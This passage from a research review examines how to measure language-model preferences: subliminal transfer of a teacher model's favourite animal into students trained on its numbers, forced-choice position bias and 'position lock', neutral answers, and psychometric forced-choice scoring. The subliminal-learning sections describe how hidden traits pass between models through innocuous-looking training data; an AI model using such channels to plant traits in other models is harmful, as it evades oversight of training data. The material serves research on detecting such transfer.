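The training method matters as much as the prompt. These students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. At rank 32, the wolf's share under the matching Qwen prompt reached 50.4%. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles. Dolphins showed no effect, though they were the strongest case Gisler and colleagues found in a different model. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect vanished. Failing to find transfer at rank 8,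 the setting in Cloud's experiments on open models, is therefore weak evidence that an animal can't transfer.

### When the probabilities move and the answers don't

Kim and Choi trained student models using only a judge's scores for strings of syllables or numbers, and measured the effect mainly by the preference margin between two animals' names. Each student had a twin with the same initial weights and prompts, but the twin's judge had a different favourite animal.

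Combining two student models, two ways of giving the judge its favourite, two kinds of string and six pairs of animals gives 48 conditions. Two of these were never judged because too few of the student's strings met the format rules. The remaining 46 each have 8 to 28 pairs of students.

The paper's condition-by-condition table confirms that the margin shifted towards the judge's animal in 18 conditions. In 17 of them, the result holds at a false-discovery rate of 5%, at which about one such finding in twenty should be false. The eighteenth narrowly misses that threshold, at 5.6%. Under a stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the conditions, 10 results hold at a false-discovery rate of 10%. No condition showed a statistically significant shift away from the judge's animal.

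The sampled answers are much less convincing. Kim and Choi counted only replies that began with one of the two animals' names. The choice moved towards the judge's animal in only two of the 12 conditions, by just 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points (half the gap between the twins). One of those two is not among the 18 with an established shift in the margin. In a third condition, the choice moved 0.6 points away from the judge's animal, on similarly weak evidence.

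These samples came from 40 templates that named both animals, each shown in both orders, so they were not answers to open questions either. For the open questions, Kim and Choi measured the log-probability of each name as the start of the answer. They could not interpret this measure in 25 of the 46 conditions, because training had made both names much less likely as opening words. It moved clearly in three of the other 21, and all three also had an established shift in the margin.

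They also had log-probabilities for the forced choices, but did not rely on them for individual pairs of students because the result often reversed when the two names swapped places.

Scoring a reply by the first animal it mentions also miscounts refusals. Between 22 and 25% of the untrained models' replies mentioned both animals but declined to choose, as in "I don't have a preference for either warblers or slugs." This scoring would count that reply as a choice of warblers. In one condition, training changed which animal the student mentioned first but not which one it chose, so the scores would have shown a shift in preference that didn't happen.

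### Greedy or sampled, and whose answers?

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, compare greedy decoding with sampling, but for the teacher. They trained this teacher, a model that handles both images and text, to prefer pictures of one animal. It then counted coloured shapes and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, either greedily or by sampling at a temperature of 1.0. They trained a student on 8,000 such examples.

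The students took the same test in both cases. Each student received six photographs labelled A to F and a question such as "Which image would you keep?" The researchers recorded the letter with the highest first-token probability. They repeated this greedy forced choice among six options over 1,200 sets of photographs.

In a model with 3 billion parameters, greedily decoded numbers raised the choice of pandas from 30.5% in the control student to 40.4%, while sampled numbers raised it by only 1.6 points. But the choice of lions rose by over five points with either method, and in a model with 7 billion parameters, the choice of dolphins rose more with sampled numbers (6.0 points) than with greedy ones (3.3). Nief and colleagues found a similar split in text models, where greedy teachers worked best for cats and higher temperatures for eagles. They suggest that the better method depends on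 the teacher's confidence. If the teacher's bias makes one digit the clear favourite, greedy decoding picks that digit every time. If the bias only makes several digits somewhat more likely, greedy decoding loses most of the bias and sampling preserves it.

None of these studies compares the same student's greedy and sampled answers. In the panda result, each set of photographs gives an all-or-nothing answer, so a rise of ten points means that the panda took the lead in a net one set out of ten. It may have won those sets narrowly or by a wide margin. Where the panda rose but stayed behind another animal, the count doesn't show the change, as in the earlier example of the shrew that never overtook the dog.

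### Any training moves favourites

Training itself may change which favourite a student names, whatever its teacher prefers. At rank 2, Nief and colleagues' student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before learning from a wolf-lover's numbers and 1.0% afterwards. Kim and Choi have an even clearer case. In one condition, students whose judge loved elephants moved their margin towards elephants by 0.79 on average, which more than doubles the ratio of the two names' probabilities. But their twins, whose judge loved tigers, moved towards elephants by 0.88, so the first shift alone doesn't show that the students picked up their judge's preference.

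The usual remedy is to train a control student on a neutral teacher's output, which removes the general effects of training on number lists or paraphrases. But a neutral teacher typically has no system prompt, so any remaining difference could come from the other teacher having a system prompt about animals, whichever animal it named. Comparing the target trait with other traits controls for this.

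Suppose we train one student for each of several animals, then measure how much more or less often each student names every animal on the list than the untrained model did. The results form a square table, called a confusion matrix. Its diagonal holds the changes for the animals that the students' own teachers loved. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| Teacher's favourite | Change for owl | Change for wolf | Change for dragon |
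|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | +5 | −2 | +9 |
| Wolf | 0 | +3 | +9 |
| Dragon | 0 | −2 | +14 |

The dragon's 14 points look impressive, but the other two students also gained 9 points for dragons. To separate the two influences, we can fit a simple statistical model to the table:

change(*i*, *j*) = μ + *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + γ*d*ᵢⱼ + noise.

Here μ is the overall average, *r*ᵢ is how much more or less often student *i* names everything on the list, and *c*ⱼ is how much animal *j* rises or falls in every student. The indicator *d*ᵢⱼ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the extra rise an animal gets when the student's own teacher loved it. In a complete square table, γ equals the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells, which in the example is 7.3 − 2.3, or 5 points. If γ is positive and larger than noise would produce, the students have picked up their own teachers' favourites.

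The row term is useful when training changes how willing a model is to answer at all. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen refused questions about politicians less often after learning from a politician-lover's output. That alone could raise several politicians' scores, and *r*ᵢ would absorb the rise.

This test takes little work with open questions, because one tally of a student's answers fills an entire row. If each trait needs its own test, researchers can skip some off-diagonal cells, as long as the rest still connect every row and column.

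γ can mislead in two ways. Shares of answers add up to 100%, so a gain for one animal lowers the share of others. Suppose a model names only three animals, and each student's training raises its target's share by 20 points and lowers each of the other two by 10. γ is then 30, although no animal rose by more than 20. γ is also an average, so a strong effect for one animal can make it positive even if the effects for five others are weak. The whole table should appear next to γ.

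Kim and Choi made a similar check by scoring all twelve of their animals. In one condition, only the warbler gained relative to the twin student, as it should have. In another, the margin between elephant and tiger moved towards elephant because tiger's score fell. Elephant did no better than the ten animals that neither judge had mentioned.

### Two faults of reading probabilities

Since sampled answers miss small shifts, it is tempting to rely on the model's probabilities alone. This has problems of its own.

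*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different ways of writing the same answer compete for probability. Suppose a model gives "Owl" 12%, "owl" 10%, "Owls" 8% and "Dolphin" 20%. The owl has 30% in total, but the most probable single string is "Dolphin". The paper's remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, which corrects for some strings being more common in general. This was meant for questions with right answers. When the question is about a favourite animal, the correction changes what we measure, because it discounts a model's general tendency to say "dog", which may be worth recording.

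Kim and Choi's results show that the problem persists. In two of their conditions, the size of the shift in the margin was a poor guide to the answers. The shift was about twice as large for sloths and lemurs as for warblers and slugs, yet only the condition with warblers and slugs showed any sign of a change in choice. The forms of the names explained the difference. The warbler's gain reached "Warbler", the capitalised singular that begins a direct answer, even though the plural fell. The sloth's gain did not reach "Sloth", and the lowercase form moved the other way. Training can therefore push the forms of a name in opposite directions, as well as change how they split a fixed total. A margin measured with one sentence template may not carry over to the form the model would use in its answer.

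Adding up the probabilities of all the forms of an answer helps, and Kim and Choi did this for their open questions. A string match on sampled answers does it automatically.

The second fault is that the option letter with the highest first-token probability may not be the option the model chooses in its written reply. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two and found that they disagreed more than 60% of the time in the worst cases. A chat model often starts with "Sure" or "I", and the ranking of A, B and C at that position then compares replies that start with an option letter, which the model was not about to give.

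Newer models follow format instructions better, which should make the mismatch rarer, but researchers still need to check for it. Hatami and colleagues told their models to answer with a letter only, and also asked them to find a named animal among the six photographs. The students' first tokens, read in the same way, were right almost every time. This shows that the letters carried information, but an identification task can't prove that a written answer about preferences would match. In Kim and Choi's Qwen students, choices predicted from the probabilities correlated with sampled choices at 0.59 to 0.84, so the probabilities were a useful but imperfect guide.

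The mismatch is worst for open questions. In four of Kim and Choi's conditions with a small Llama model, the chance that an untrained student would begin its answer with one of the two animals was between one in nine million and one in ten billion. Two such probabilities can be compared precisely, but practically no user will ever see either answer.

### Where counting first answers works

The top-1 score is the right choice for measuring visible behaviour. If users will ask a chat system for its favourite politician, an auditor needs the share of replies that name Trump, provided the test uses the product's own system prompt and decoding settings. Refusals and garbled replies belong in the report too, since users also see them.

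The top-1 score also detects strong preferences well. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.06% to 78%, and with the right controls, the change is clear without log-probabilities. If the score also stays high across 50 wordings and several system prompts, that is good evidence of a stable preference.

An unchanged score rules out only a large effect. Kim and Choi's typical shift changed the ratio between two names by about 7%. If training raised the odds of "owl" by the same proportion in a model that names the owl 10% of the time, the new share would be about 10.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 36,000 answers from each of the two models, even if every wording of the question behaved alike. With the standard test's 10,000 answers, a shift this small would usually go undetected.

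## What does a forced choice reveal, and what can it create?

A forced choice can detect a change in a rarely given answer with far fewer samples than an open question. Suppose training doubles the strength of "shrew", so that it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of free answers. A researcher would need about 23,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Now suppose the models choose between the shrew and another animal that started out equally strong and didn't change. Under Luce's rule, the shrew's share rises from 50% to 67%, and about 135 answers from each model are enough.

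Researchers also force choices because many models avoid taking sides. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models compared abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, and could answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The share of comparisons answered this way ranged from 48 to 100% across models. Without a forced trade-off, a model can endorse every value, and we learn little about which one it would give up. Psychologists give people forced-choice questionnaires for similar reasons, and developers use forced choices to compare AI judges.

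A forced-choice test records a winner even when the model has no preference. The answer then depends on something else, such as the order of the options, the wording of the question or the software the researcher uses to access the model.

### What counterbalancing does to position bias

The size and direction of position bias depend on the model and the subject. Blumer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two baby names 82% of the time, but the first of two numbers 63%. GPT-5 mini favored the second of two invented cities, picking the first only 39% of the time.

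Counterbalancing deals with position bias by averaging over both orders. If a model picks the owl 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average is 75%, which is 15 points from each result. The average equals the underlying preference if coming first adds as many points as coming second takes away.

A strong bias can't work like that, because no share can rise above 100%. A more realistic assumption is that position multiplies the odds. Suppose a model would choose the owl over the dolphin 75% of the time, or at odds of three to one, if position had no effect, and its bias multiplies the odds of the first option by nine. The owl then wins 96% of the time when it comes first (odds of 27 to one) and 25% when it comes second (odds of one to three). The average, 61%, understates the preference. The stronger the bias, the closer the average gets to 50%, whichever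 animal the model favours.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages gives three to one again. But this doesn't work if the model always picks the same position, since the odds are then infinite in one order and zero in the other.

### Position lock

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* studies this extreme case, which it calls position lock, where a model returns the same letter whatever the options are. The paper compares such a model to a student who never reads the questions and always marks the first option. If an examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student will choose each option exactly half the time, which looks like balanced judgement.

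In July 2026, the researchers put 18 dilemmas to nine models in Korean. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as consistency and mercy, and no rule or law settled it. They drew 40 single-letter answers per dilemma, 20 in each order. With *P* as the share of answers that favour one designated side, they calculated an extremity index:

extremity = the mean, over all dilemmas, of 2 × |*P* − 0.5|.

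The index is 1 if a model always picks the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. A low value can come from a model answering by position, though researchers tend to read it as a sign of soft or neutral values. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, even though the options were swapped in half the runs, so its *P* was exactly 0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, and its *P* was 0.93.

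The researchers looked for the lock by counting the dilemmas on which a model's most common letter was the same in both orders. GPT-5.5 had no such dilemmas and an extremity of 0.95. Five other models had between one and four, with extremities of 0.77 to 0.80. The remaining three had low extremities and high counts, so the researchers tested them again through different software. The table gives each model's extremity, with the number of same-letter dilemmas in brackets.

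| Model | Original client | Direct access, reasoning off | Direct access, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18) | no usable answers | 0.63 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |

An indifferent model would also sometimes favor the same letter in both orders. If each of its 20 answers per order were a fair coin flip, each letter would have a 41% chance of a majority in each order. The same letter would then win both with a probability of 2 × 0.41², or about 34%, which is about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. The counts for DeepSeek and Opus are clearly higher, but Sonnet's count of nine could be due to chance.

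Across the nine models, extremity correlates at −0.986 with the share of same-letter dilemmas. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a same-letter dilemma by definition adds almost nothing to the extremity index. The paper treats the figure only as a description.

The index alone can't separate a partial lock from a mild preference, but a very low score can suggest a lock. With 40 draws per dilemma, random answers would give an extremity of about 0.13, because they seldom split exactly 20 to 20. DeepSeek's 0.06 is lower than random answers would produce. It answered "B" in 95% of draws, which makes the two sides come out almost equal.

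Opus favoured one side on some dilemmas. Its extremity was 0.62 on the seven where the letter it chose changed with the order of the options, against 0.17 on the other eleven. Selecting dilemmas this way raises the figure somewhat, because it favours those on which the model happened to pick the same side in both orders. But a coin-flipper would reach only about 0.21 under the same selection, so much of Opus's 0.62 must come from the content of the options.

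### The same model through different software

The researchers first ran the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, which adds its own hidden instructions. When they sent the same dilemmas to Opus directly, its extremity nearly doubled. An auditor could therefore have judged Opus weakly committed or fairly committed, depending on which route they used.

The paper partly blames the client for suppressing the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps that some models write before they answer. For Opus, the evidence suggests a different cause. Its extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the client changed, but reasoning was off both before and after. Turning reasoning on left the index about the same and reduced the same-letter dilemmas from seven to four. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts. In a separate English-language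 test of the later Claude Opus 5, raising the effort setting increased the share of prompts with reasoning from zero to 22%, while the extremity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96.

The client's hidden instructions are a plausible cause, but the researchers could not reproduce the effect. When they added a general system prompt for AI agents to the direct connection, Opus's choice shares moved by an average of 17 percentage points, but not towards the pattern it had shown through the client. For DeepSeek, the client and the reasoning setting changed together, so we can't tell which one ended the lock.

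The paper proposes reporting position lock separately. The researcher asks every question in both orders and publishes, next to the extremity, the share of questions on which the most common letter stays the same. If that share is higher than chance would produce, a low extremity doesn't count as evidence of neutrality. The researcher can then also report the extremity for just the questions on which the letter changed. The paper treats the readings with reasoning on only as readings in which the content of the options affected the answer, not as the models' true values.

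Comparisons between models need the same check. A fully locked model has a *P* near 0.5 on every dilemma, so it never clearly takes the opposite side from another model. DeepSeek therefore had no clear disagreements with the other eight models, which could be mistaken for agreement. Clear disagreements are more trustworthy, because each model must have leaned to one side despite the swapped options. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-3 took opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas, even after the researchers excluded cases in which either model was within ten points of an even split.

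### Refusals that turn into choices

Some models decline to choose even when the instructions don't allow it. With direct access, Opus refused on 74 of 720 draws, sometimes replying that one letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. Through the subscriber client it never refused. In a separate run, Opus refused 85 times without the agent prompt and never with it, which shows that a system prompt alone can produce this difference.

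The software that reads the answers can also create a choice. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of its 40 replies, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The first version of the researchers' program accepted any A or B that appeared in a reply, so it counted these replies as choices. The program tended to extract the same letter in both orders, which made Haiku seem to have a position lock on that dilemma. The lock disappeared when the researchers accepted only replies that began with a letter. They could find and fix the mistake because they had saved the full replies.

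### What happens when a model may stay neutral

*Mind the Gap* directly tests the effect of a neutral option. It starts from an earlier protocol that forces every choice and compares a model's stated preferences with its revealed ones. It then adds two answers, "equal" and "it depends", first to the stated-preference questions only and then to the revealed-preference questions as well.

Each pair of the 16 values appears in both orders and five wordings, which makes 1,200 stated-preference questions per model. All answers come from greedy decoding. The stated ranking is based on the share of comparisons each value wins. The revealed ranking uses a chess-style rating calculated from each value's wins and losses in the 3,000 dilemmas described earlier.

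Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When the stated questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation varied widely across models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, it was about 0.2. When only the stated questions allowed neutral answers, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' correlations rose too. When both allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

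With 16 values, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time. Llama's original correlation of 0.2 is therefore compatible with no relationship, while 0.7 is not. Noise could also produce the negative correlations in the last condition, so they don't have to mean that models act against their stated values.

These changes depend on the researchers' decision to drop neutral answers from both rankings. In the stated ranking, this removes comparisons in which a forced answer might have been nearly arbitrary. The remaining comparisons are those on which the model took a position, and they produce a ranking closer to the model's forced choices in the dilemmas.

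Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking. Suppose a model compares creativity with 15 other values. It gives neutral answers for 13 of them and prefers creativity to the remaining two, which are both weak. When it compares privacy with 15 other values, it never answers neutrally and prefers privacy to 12 of them. Creativity then ranks above privacy, with a win rate of 100% against 80%. If we instead count each neutral answer as half a win, creativity falls to 57% and privacy stays at 80%, which reverses their order. Neither rule is obviously right, because "it depends" may not mean that two values are equally important.

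The main problem with measuring revealed preferences is that neutral answers can leave too few choices to analyze. Some 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered "equal" about 70% of the time. A ranking of 16 values is then based on the few dilemmas in which the model chose, and these may be unusual. The researchers excluded models from the correlation results if more than 99% of their answers were neutral. They kept the others, although they warn that the correlation is an unreliable summary when so many answers are missing.

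So Llama's 0.7 shows only that the comparisons on which it took a position produce an order similar to the one from its forced decisions, not that it has a consistent ordering of all 16 values. The link with general ability also depends on the protocol. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones tended to have higher correlations when only the stated questions allowed neutrality (a rank correlation of 0.58), but the other two conditions showed no clear link.

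The researchers also tried to raise the correlation between stated and revealed preferences by putting a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and telling it to follow the ranking strictly in the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation instead, including in every Claude model they tested. A stated ranking that omits most of a model's neutral answers may be a poor guide to how the model decides a particular case.

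### Free answers and fixed formats

A researcher can force a choice by asking for one, or by using software that accepts only the permitted answers. A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 found that these two methods can give considerably different results. The models chose between twelve tasks, but didn't carry them out. Ten came from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models. They were the five tasks Claude Opus 4 had favoured most, such as designing a deep-sea creature, and the five it had favoured least, such as engineering a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

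In the free format, the models could write up to 1,000 tokens, and another model worked out which task they had picked, if any. In the structured format, they had to return one of the two options. Both formats used five wordings of the question. The researcher then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and set the rating of "Do nothing" to zero. This gives the scale a natural zero, which choice models normally lack. A positive rating means that the model is more likely to pick the task than "Do nothing".

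Every task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats. The size of the ratings depended on the format, and some of the differences were probably too large to be sampling error. Part of the reason is that both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in the free format, which left little evidence about how those tasks compared. The structured format supplied that evidence by ruling out refusals. The free format also let the models reason before answering, which could have changed their choices. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

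Here we can be fairly confident that both models prefer designing the creature to doing nothing, and doing nothing to engineering the virus. The structured format also ranks the harmful tasks, but it is doubtful whether that ranking means much for a model that would refuse all of them.

### Choices between arbitrary options

Blumer and colleagues found that models usually don't choose at random, even when they have no reason to favour either option. The preference for larger numbers described earlier is one example. With baby names, four of their five models chose a name that starts with a vowel over one that doesn't about three quarters of the time. All five favoured names that were more common among babies born in 2020, and leaned slightly towards names with soft sounds.

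A forced choice always has a winner, so even a meaningless ordering of the items will appear to favour some feature. To check for this, Blumer and colleagues put the items in random order and picked the higher-ranked item in every pair. In three such simulations, the larger number won 41%, 48% and 55% of the time. With the real models, it won 70 to 79% of the time, well outside that range.

The wording of the question can also create an ordering. With one of the 50 wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which of two options it would "put first", and it almost always picked the name that came first in the alphabet. In an earlier set of comparisons between numbers, only 0.2% of the answers to this wording were exceptions to a single order. When the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy", about a third were exceptions. The most consistent answers therefore came from a question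 that the model could treat as a sorting task, so consistency is a poor sign of preference when the wording supplies a rule for ordering the options.

Small differences in grammar also affected the choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to pick the first option more often when the prompt was a command, such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards", than when it was a question.

If a model keeps choosing the larger number when the order and wording change, that counts as a preference under the working definition, even though it seems trivial. A forced choice between two bare numbers can't show whether this preference is more than a tie-breaker, a small influence that settles the answer only when nothing else does. To find out, we could attach something the model disfavours to the larger number and see whether the model still chooses it.

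### Indecision

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives a formal account of what forcing a choice removes. The paper considers people who help design an automated decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys, and tests its ideas by simulation. It assumes that a person has several priorities, each of which can favour either option.

For a given pair of options, *s*⁺ is the total weight of evidence for the first option, and *s*⁻ is the total for the second. Their sum, *r*, measures how much is at stake, and their difference, *κ*, measures how strongly the evidence favours one option. The person is indifferent if *r* is below some threshold. If *r* is above it but *κ* is small compared with *r*, the person is conflicted. In the paper's examples, someone may be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich,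 but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or 1,000 strangers.

The Bradley-Terry model corresponds to the special case in which both thresholds are zero, and it uses only the difference *κ*. Suppose one person's evidence is 0.45 for the first option and 0.40 for the second, while another person's is 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 for both, so at the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, each chooses the first option 62% of the time. Their forced-choice scores are therefore identical, although the first person faces a painful dilemma and the other hardly cares.

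Flanigan and Si then simulated people choosing which of five candidates should receive a resource. Each candidate had five features, and a learning program estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. When the simulated people were undecided but had to answer, they flipped a coin, followed their single most important priority, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The program assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, and its errors in estimating the weights were 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. The learned rules still made good decisions on average, losing at most 2.6% of the available benefit, but in the worst cases they lost 17 to 39%.

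Letting people report indecision reduced the error considerably. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale that goes up to 2. With forced answers it was 0.16, even though those answers followed the program's assumptions exactly. When the program discarded undecided answers, it was 0.34. Undecided answers are informative because they show that the evidence is either weak or nearly balanced. Discarding them also biases the remaining data, since the missing pairs are not a random selection. Letting people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

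*Mind the Gap* also discards neutral answers, and its correlations rose when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers. The two results are compatible because agreement between two rankings is different from the accuracy of either one. Removing hard comparisons can increase agreement while discarding information about how close the values are. Researchers could instead keep the neutral answers and fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model that treats a tie as a third outcome, which is most likely when two strengths are close. Statisticians have had such versions since the late 1960s.

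A neutral option doesn't solve every problem that Flanigan and Si identify. Some priorities concern a whole set of decisions, and a question about just one of those decisions can't reveal them. Suppose a woman must divide two gifts between Ann and Bob. She mainly wants them to get one each, but slightly favours Ann, who is family. If we ask about each gift separately, without saying where the other one goes, fairness gives her no reason to pick either person, so she picks Ann both times. A program that learns from these answers will wrongly give Ann both gifts. To discover the woman's concern for fairness, we would have to ask about the whole division.

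Allowing neutral answers can also make a full ranking impossible. The simulated people reported indecision only when they were undecided, with some noise. Flanigan and Si concede that real people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding. Chat models may overuse it for other reasons, such as training that rewards even-handed answers. If a model answers "it depends" to every question, no statistical method can recover a ranking from its answers. *Mind the Gap* reports that some models nearly do this, and defends dropping neutral answers on the grounds that they would fill the ranking with ties.

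A researcher who needs a full ranking can ask about every pair with neutral options, then ask again without them about the pairs that got a neutral answer. These forced answers are useful if the model will have to act in such cases after release. The researcher should keep them separate from the first set and check each one in both orders and several wordings. If the same option keeps winning, the model has at least a weak preference that the neutral answer did not show. If the winner changes with the order or the wording, it is better to record a tie.

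## What have psychologists learned from forced-choice questionnaires?

Psychologists have used forced-choice questionnaires since the 1940s, because people can easily distort their ratings of themselves. The format has a problem of its own, which researchers took decades to fix, and then only partly. Researchers have recently started giving these questionnaires to language models, whose developers train them to give answers that people approve of.

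### Ratings that flatter

Most personality questionnaires ask people to rate statements such as "I am careful over detail" on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, list several ways these ratings can mislead. Some people agree with almost any statement, even with both "I am tidy" and "I am messy" (acquiescence). Some prefer the ends of the scale and others the middle, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 4. When managers rate their staff, a single strong impression of an employee often affects every rating they give that person.

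People may also "fake good", deliberately presenting themselves too favourably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) reviews earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. When researchers told people to fake, scores based mainly on ratings rose by 0.50 standard deviations compared with a separate group who answered honestly, and by 0.70 compared with the same people's honest answers. A rise of 0.70 would lift an average person above about 76% of honest respondents. Real job applicants scored 0.30 to 0.70 standard deviations higher than people with no job at stake.

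A forced-choice questionnaire presents statements in small blocks, such as:

- I am careful over detail
- I enjoy working with others
- I manage to relax easily

The respondent ranks the three statements from most to least accurate. An applicant who would have given all three the top rating must now put one last. If all three would impress an employer equally, no order is more flattering than another, so the applicant gains nothing by lying. Respondents also can't agree with every statement, and there are no rating categories for them to interpret differently.

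This works only if the statements are equally flattering. Test designers therefore ask judges to rate how desirable each characteristic is, and put statements with similar average ratings in the same block. This is called desirability matching. An applicant for an accounting job can still guess that this employer cares most about detail.

### The same total for everyone

The traditional scoring method has respondents rank the statements in each block of three, and gives two points to the trait whose statement is ranked first, one point to the second and none to the third. Each block is worth three points, so everyone who completes ten blocks gets a total of 30. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, from the Latin *ipse* ("himself"), because they compare one person's traits with each other. Normative scores place different people on a common scale.

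Suppose we know how careful, sociable and calm Clara and David each are, on a scale from 0 to 10. They answer ten blocks like the one above, and each person always ranks the statements in the order of their own true levels.

| | Careful | Sociable | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's true level | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| David's true level | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Clara's points | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
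| David's points | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

The points correctly show that Clara is more careful than she is calm. But they make David look much calmer than Clara, although he is actually less calm than she is. Someone with true levels of 4, 3 and 2 would get the same points as Clara.

The fixed total also distorts correlations, because a higher score on one trait lowers the total left for the others. With *k* equally variable traits, the average correlation between their scores must be −1/(*k* − 1), regardless of how the traits are actually related. That is −0.5 for three traits and about −0.03 for thirty. The scores' covariances with any outside measure, such as job performance, must also add up to zero, so if carefulness scores are positively related to performance, scores on at least one other trait must be negatively related to it.

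Forced choices between a language model's values have the same limitation. The forced version of *Mind the Gap* requires a model to choose one value from every pair of 16 values, so the values' win rates average 50% for every model. Privacy might win 70% of its comparisons in one model and 60% in another. The first model ranks privacy higher relative to its other values, but may not give privacy more weight than the second model does.

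### Recovering the traits

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, replaced the points with a statistical model based on item response theory, which treats each answer as evidence about an unobserved trait and allows some questions to be more informative than others. Their model is called Thurstonian because it uses Thurstone's idea that an option's utility fluctuates, and people choose whichever option has the higher utility at that moment.

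The first step is to recode each ranking as a set of pairwise outcomes. Clara's ranking becomes three outcomes: careful over sociable, careful over calm, and sociable over calm. A block of four statements gives six outcomes, but if people mark only the statements most and least like them, the outcome between the two unmarked statements is unknown.

The second step ties each outcome to the two traits involved. If the first statement measures trait *t*₁ and the second measures *t*₂, then

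P(first over second) = Φ((*c* + λ₁*t*₁ − λ₂*t*₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

As before, Φ is the normal distribution function and the σs measure noise. The constant *c* measures how much more appealing the first statement generally is than the second. Each λ, called a loading, measures how strongly a statement's appeal rises with its trait. A loading is negative for a statement such as "I struggle to organise my paperwork", which appeals less to more conscientious people. Psychologists call such statements negatively keyed.

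In the third step, software estimates the loadings and other constants from the correlations between outcomes across many respondents. It then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's answers, assuming the traits follow a bell curve in the population.

These trait levels can be normative if the questionnaire contains the right pairs. Suppose *c* is zero, both loadings are 0.8 and both noise variances are 0.36. Someone one standard deviation above average on the first trait and average on the second picks the first statement 83% of the time. Someone one standard deviation higher than this person on both traits also picks it 83% of the time, because the probability depends only on the difference between the traits. If we replace the second statement with a negatively keyed one with a loading of −0.8, the probability depends on their sum instead. The first person still picks the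 first statement 83% of the time, but the second person now picks it 99.8% of the time. With both the sum and the difference, we can work out each trait.

### When the repair fails

Without negatively keyed statements, the method may estimate traits very poorly. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares simulated questionnaires that measured two traits with pairs of statements. When every statement was positively keyed, the estimated traits correlated with the true ones at about 0.35 if the two traits were positively correlated, and at about 0.6 if they were unrelated. Including negatively keyed statements raised the correlation to about 0.87 with 12 statements per trait and 0.92 with 24.

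Measuring more traits helps. With five traits whose correlations averaged about zero, pairs of positively keyed statements gave a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.89 for mixed pairs. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares concluded that positively keyed statements are enough when there are many traits without strong positive correlations. However, in simulations for *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) found that scores from statements keyed the same way remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits, and that reliability was too low in most realistic conditions.

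Real respondents also give less information by choosing than by rating. In a test of the method on 438 British volunteers, trait scores from the two formats correlated at 0.69 to 0.82. The forced-choice scores had reliabilities of 0.60 to 0.77, about 0.1 lower than the ratings.

It is also uncertain whether the new scores predict behaviour better than the old points. Martínez and Salgado cite one comparison in which the new scores predicted slightly better and another in which the old points did. In a small meta-analysis of one questionnaire, with 611 people, the old points had a correlation of 0.38 with performance and the new scores had a correlation of zero.

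Negatively keyed statements also make faking easy. Anyone who wants to impress will choose "I am careful over detail" over "I get stressed out easily". So the pairs that best reveal a person's overall level often have an obvious best answer, and desirability matching is meant to exclude such pairs.

### How much less do people fake?

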